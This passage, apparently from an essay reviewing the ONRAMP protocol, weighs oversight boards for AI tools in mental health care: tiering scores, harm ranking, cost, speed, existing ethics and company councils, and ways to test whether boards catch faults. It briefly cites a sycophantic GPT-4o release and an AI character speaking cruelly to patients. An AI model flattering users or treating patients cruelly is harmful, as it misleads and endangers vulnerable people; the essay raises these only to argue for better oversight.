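The board would approve each treatment module before its first use and then meet every three months. Under the suggested yearly plan, it tests the emergency stops early in the year, then looks for groups of patients whom the system serves badly. Later it reviews security and rehearses an emergency, and finally it rates the risks again and publishes a summary. Members could see session logs, incident reports and patients' comments, subject to privacy controls.

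Adverse events, major software updates and serious requests from patients or therapists would trigger extra board meetings. Before an update, the board would want to see what had changed, a new test of the emergency stops and a plan for returning to the old version. It would also decide whether patients needed to consent again. Ideally, clinics that adopted the protocol would have to follow the board's decisions.

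Rahangdale and colleagues call this human-in-the-loop oversight. That is a very loose use of the term, because a board member may read the log of a session three months after it took place.

The protocol also divides the work among the members. The engineer audits for bias, and the clinician signs off on the audit. If the engineer built the software, they are auditing their own work. The patient representative helps review scenes and characters for cultural problems but is only "informed" about bias audits and emergencies. That seems a waste, because patients may know better than anyone else on the board what it is like when a session goes wrong.

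### Which clinics need a board

Rahangdale and colleagues acknowledge that a standing board is realistic only for large research institutions and well-funded companies, and they propose three tiers. Tier 1 has the full board. In tier 2, a hospital gives the work to an existing committee, which reviews the system twice a year and before major updates. In tier 3, a small practice uses the protocol's checklists, and a named clinician signs them.

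A clinic finds its tier by rating seven factors from 0 to 3 and adding the ratings. A total of 14 or more means tier 1, and 7 or less means tier 3. The table applies the published scale to three invented services. The trauma clinic has fewer than 25 patients and uses software that chooses exposures by itself.

| Factor | Trauma clinic, well funded | Same clinic after budget cuts | Large wellness app |
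|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical risk | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sensitivity of the data | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Number of users | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Stage of use | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Independence of the AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gaps in staff training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lack of staff and money | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Tier | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The well-funded trauma clinic ends up in the same tier as the wellness app because its small size offsets the danger of what it does. After the budget cuts, the clinic is supposed to set up a full board, which it can no longer afford. Its patients probably need more protection by then, so the score is defensible, but a rule the clinic can't follow won't protect them. A simple fix would require outside review whenever high-risk patients use software that chooses exposures by itself, whatever the total score.

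The tool for ranking harms has a similar weakness. It multiplies a harm's likelihood by its severity. If both ratings run from 1 to 5, frequent mild nausea (5 × 1) scores the same as a very unlikely suicide attempt (1 × 5). Rahangdale and colleagues admit that nobody has shown the ratings can be multiplied this way, and that two reviewers might rate the same harm differently. Given how much three psychiatrists disagreed about chatbots' replies, an ethicist and an engineer could easily disagree more.

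### Committees and councils that already exist

Several kinds of body already do part of this work. The table describes their usual arrangements, which vary between countries and institutions.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | Whether it can stop a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONRAMP board | Presumably the clinic or company | Logs, incidents, feedback and planned updates | Yes, if its decisions are binding |
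| Safety monitoring board of a trial | The trial's sponsor | Harms and results in each group as the trial goes on | It recommends stopping, and the sponsor decides |
| Research ethics committee | A university, hospital or public authority | Study plans, consent forms and reports of serious problems | Yes, but only in research |
| Hospital AI committee | The hospital | What staff and the vendor provide | Within that hospital, if managers give it the power |
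| Company's expert council | The company | What the company shares | Usually not |

A trial's safety monitoring board is a useful model because its members normally have no part in running the trial and can compare treated patients with untreated ones. Smaller trials often have less oversight than this. In *Virtual reality-based versus standard cognitive behavioral therapy for paranoia*, a safety group reviewed the adverse events, but it included the trial's principal investigator, who knows the treatment best but also has the most to lose if it looks dangerous.

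An American research ethics committee must include at least one person with no other connection to the institution. The main text of the ONRAMP protocol has no such rule for its board and doesn't specify who appoints or pays the members. But ethics committees lose their authority when a product moves from research into ordinary care. A hospital's AI committee can then take over, but it has few shared standards. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a guide for clinicians, notes that no single framework exists for generative AI in mental health and that monitoring remains limited even for products the FDA has cleared.

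Companies have also set up their own councils. Grow Therapy calls the five members of its advisory panel "accountability partners". They are a clinical psychologist, a physician who studies medical AI, a philosopher who specialises in ethics, an epidemiologist who used to be a vice president at Woebot's maker, and the writer of an industry newsletter. Grow lists no patient representative or lawyer. The physician, Ethan Goh, also co-wrote the paper on coach, and Ramotar and colleagues thank all five in the company's white paper.

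Grow says the panel informs its approach but mentions no power to delay an update or suspend coach. According to Scult and colleagues, a therapist on the platform has more power to stop coach, since she can turn it off for all her clients at once. They also report that an outside security firm tests coach, including on self-harm and medical advice. The firm can at least try to make the software fail, but it's unclear whether the panel could spot a failure, because Grow hasn't published what data the panel sees.

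OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) announces a similar body to advise the company and ask questions. Spring Health gave its council the more specific task of refining and launching VERA-MH, the rubric on which its clinicians later agreed closely. Outsiders can inspect a published rubric, unlike private advice.

Good advice can fail to change a decision, as when OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite some expert testers' doubts. A board with a binding vote could have delayed the release, but its members would have had to trust a vague feeling over good test results, which many boards probably wouldn't do.

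### Cost, independence and speed

If a board meets quarterly, an incident on a random day would wait six and a half weeks, on average, for the next regular meeting. No board can step in while a patient is panicking in a headset or writing about suicide at midnight, but it can decide beforehand which events stop a session, who gets the alert and how fast that person has to respond. If Grow's panel had this power, it could set a time limit for therapists to answer alerts. A board could also let any clinician suspend the software immediately but require its own approval to restart it.

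A board can spot patterns more easily than any single therapist. Suppose an AI character says something cruel in one session out of 50. A therapist who runs 15 sessions a month would see this about once every three months and might put it down to bad luck. A board that covers 20 such therapists would have about 18 cases by its next meeting if the therapists reported them all. Reporting is the weak point, and a button for it in the therapist's software, which the protocol recommends, would probably help more than another meeting.

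A board is well suited to reviewing software updates, since the vendor can usually wait a week for an answer, but it has to know about them. A board at the charity that offered Tessa would not have known there was an update to review. And if a vendor changes its software every two weeks, five part-time members can't examine all 26 versions a year. Staff could re-run a fixed set of test conversations on each version and bring only the failures to the board.

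Cost is a serious problem for small clinics. If five members each spend eight hours on each of four meetings a year, the board takes 160 hours, which costs $32,000 at $200 an hour, before any extra meetings. A service with 10,000 patients would pay $3.20 per patient, but a clinic with 25 would pay $1,280. Rahangdale and colleagues suggest using existing committees, open-source tools and university partnerships. Small clinics that use the same product could also share a board, which would see more sessions than a board serving only one of them.

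A shared board would also be more independent, because no single clinic could replace its members after an unwelcome decision. The board might still favor the vendor if the vendor paid for it. Rahangdale and colleagues rely on public summaries to build trust, but a board summarizing its own work can leave out a lot. Readers would learn more if every summary reported the same few figures, such as how many updates the board rejected, how many sessions ended under a stop rule and how long incidents waited for review.

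### Whether boards prevent harm

Rahangdale and colleagues present no results from a clinic that has used the protocol, and they ask others to study its effects. They describe their four tools, which cover bias, cultural sensitivity, the ranking of harms and the flow of data, as unvalidated prototypes that researchers must test before anyone uses them in care or research. This is hard to reconcile with their recommendation that small practices start with the checklists and that clinical trials include them. Using a checklist as a reminder seems harmless, but a clinic shouldn't treat a low score as proof that a system is safe.

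A trial that measured harm directly would have to be very large. If 1% of patients suffered serious harm and a board cut that to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than 90 times as many per group as in the fear-of-heights trial. Researchers would also have to assign whole clinics to each group, which would require even more patients because those at the same clinic tend to have similar results.

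Testing boards with planted faults would be much cheaper. Researchers could give 20 boards the same three months of session logs, in which characters begin to stand closer to patients after an update, and count how many boards notice. They could give the same logs to 20 engineers working alone to test whether a board does better than one careful person. They could also record whether each board suspended the software or only asked for more information.
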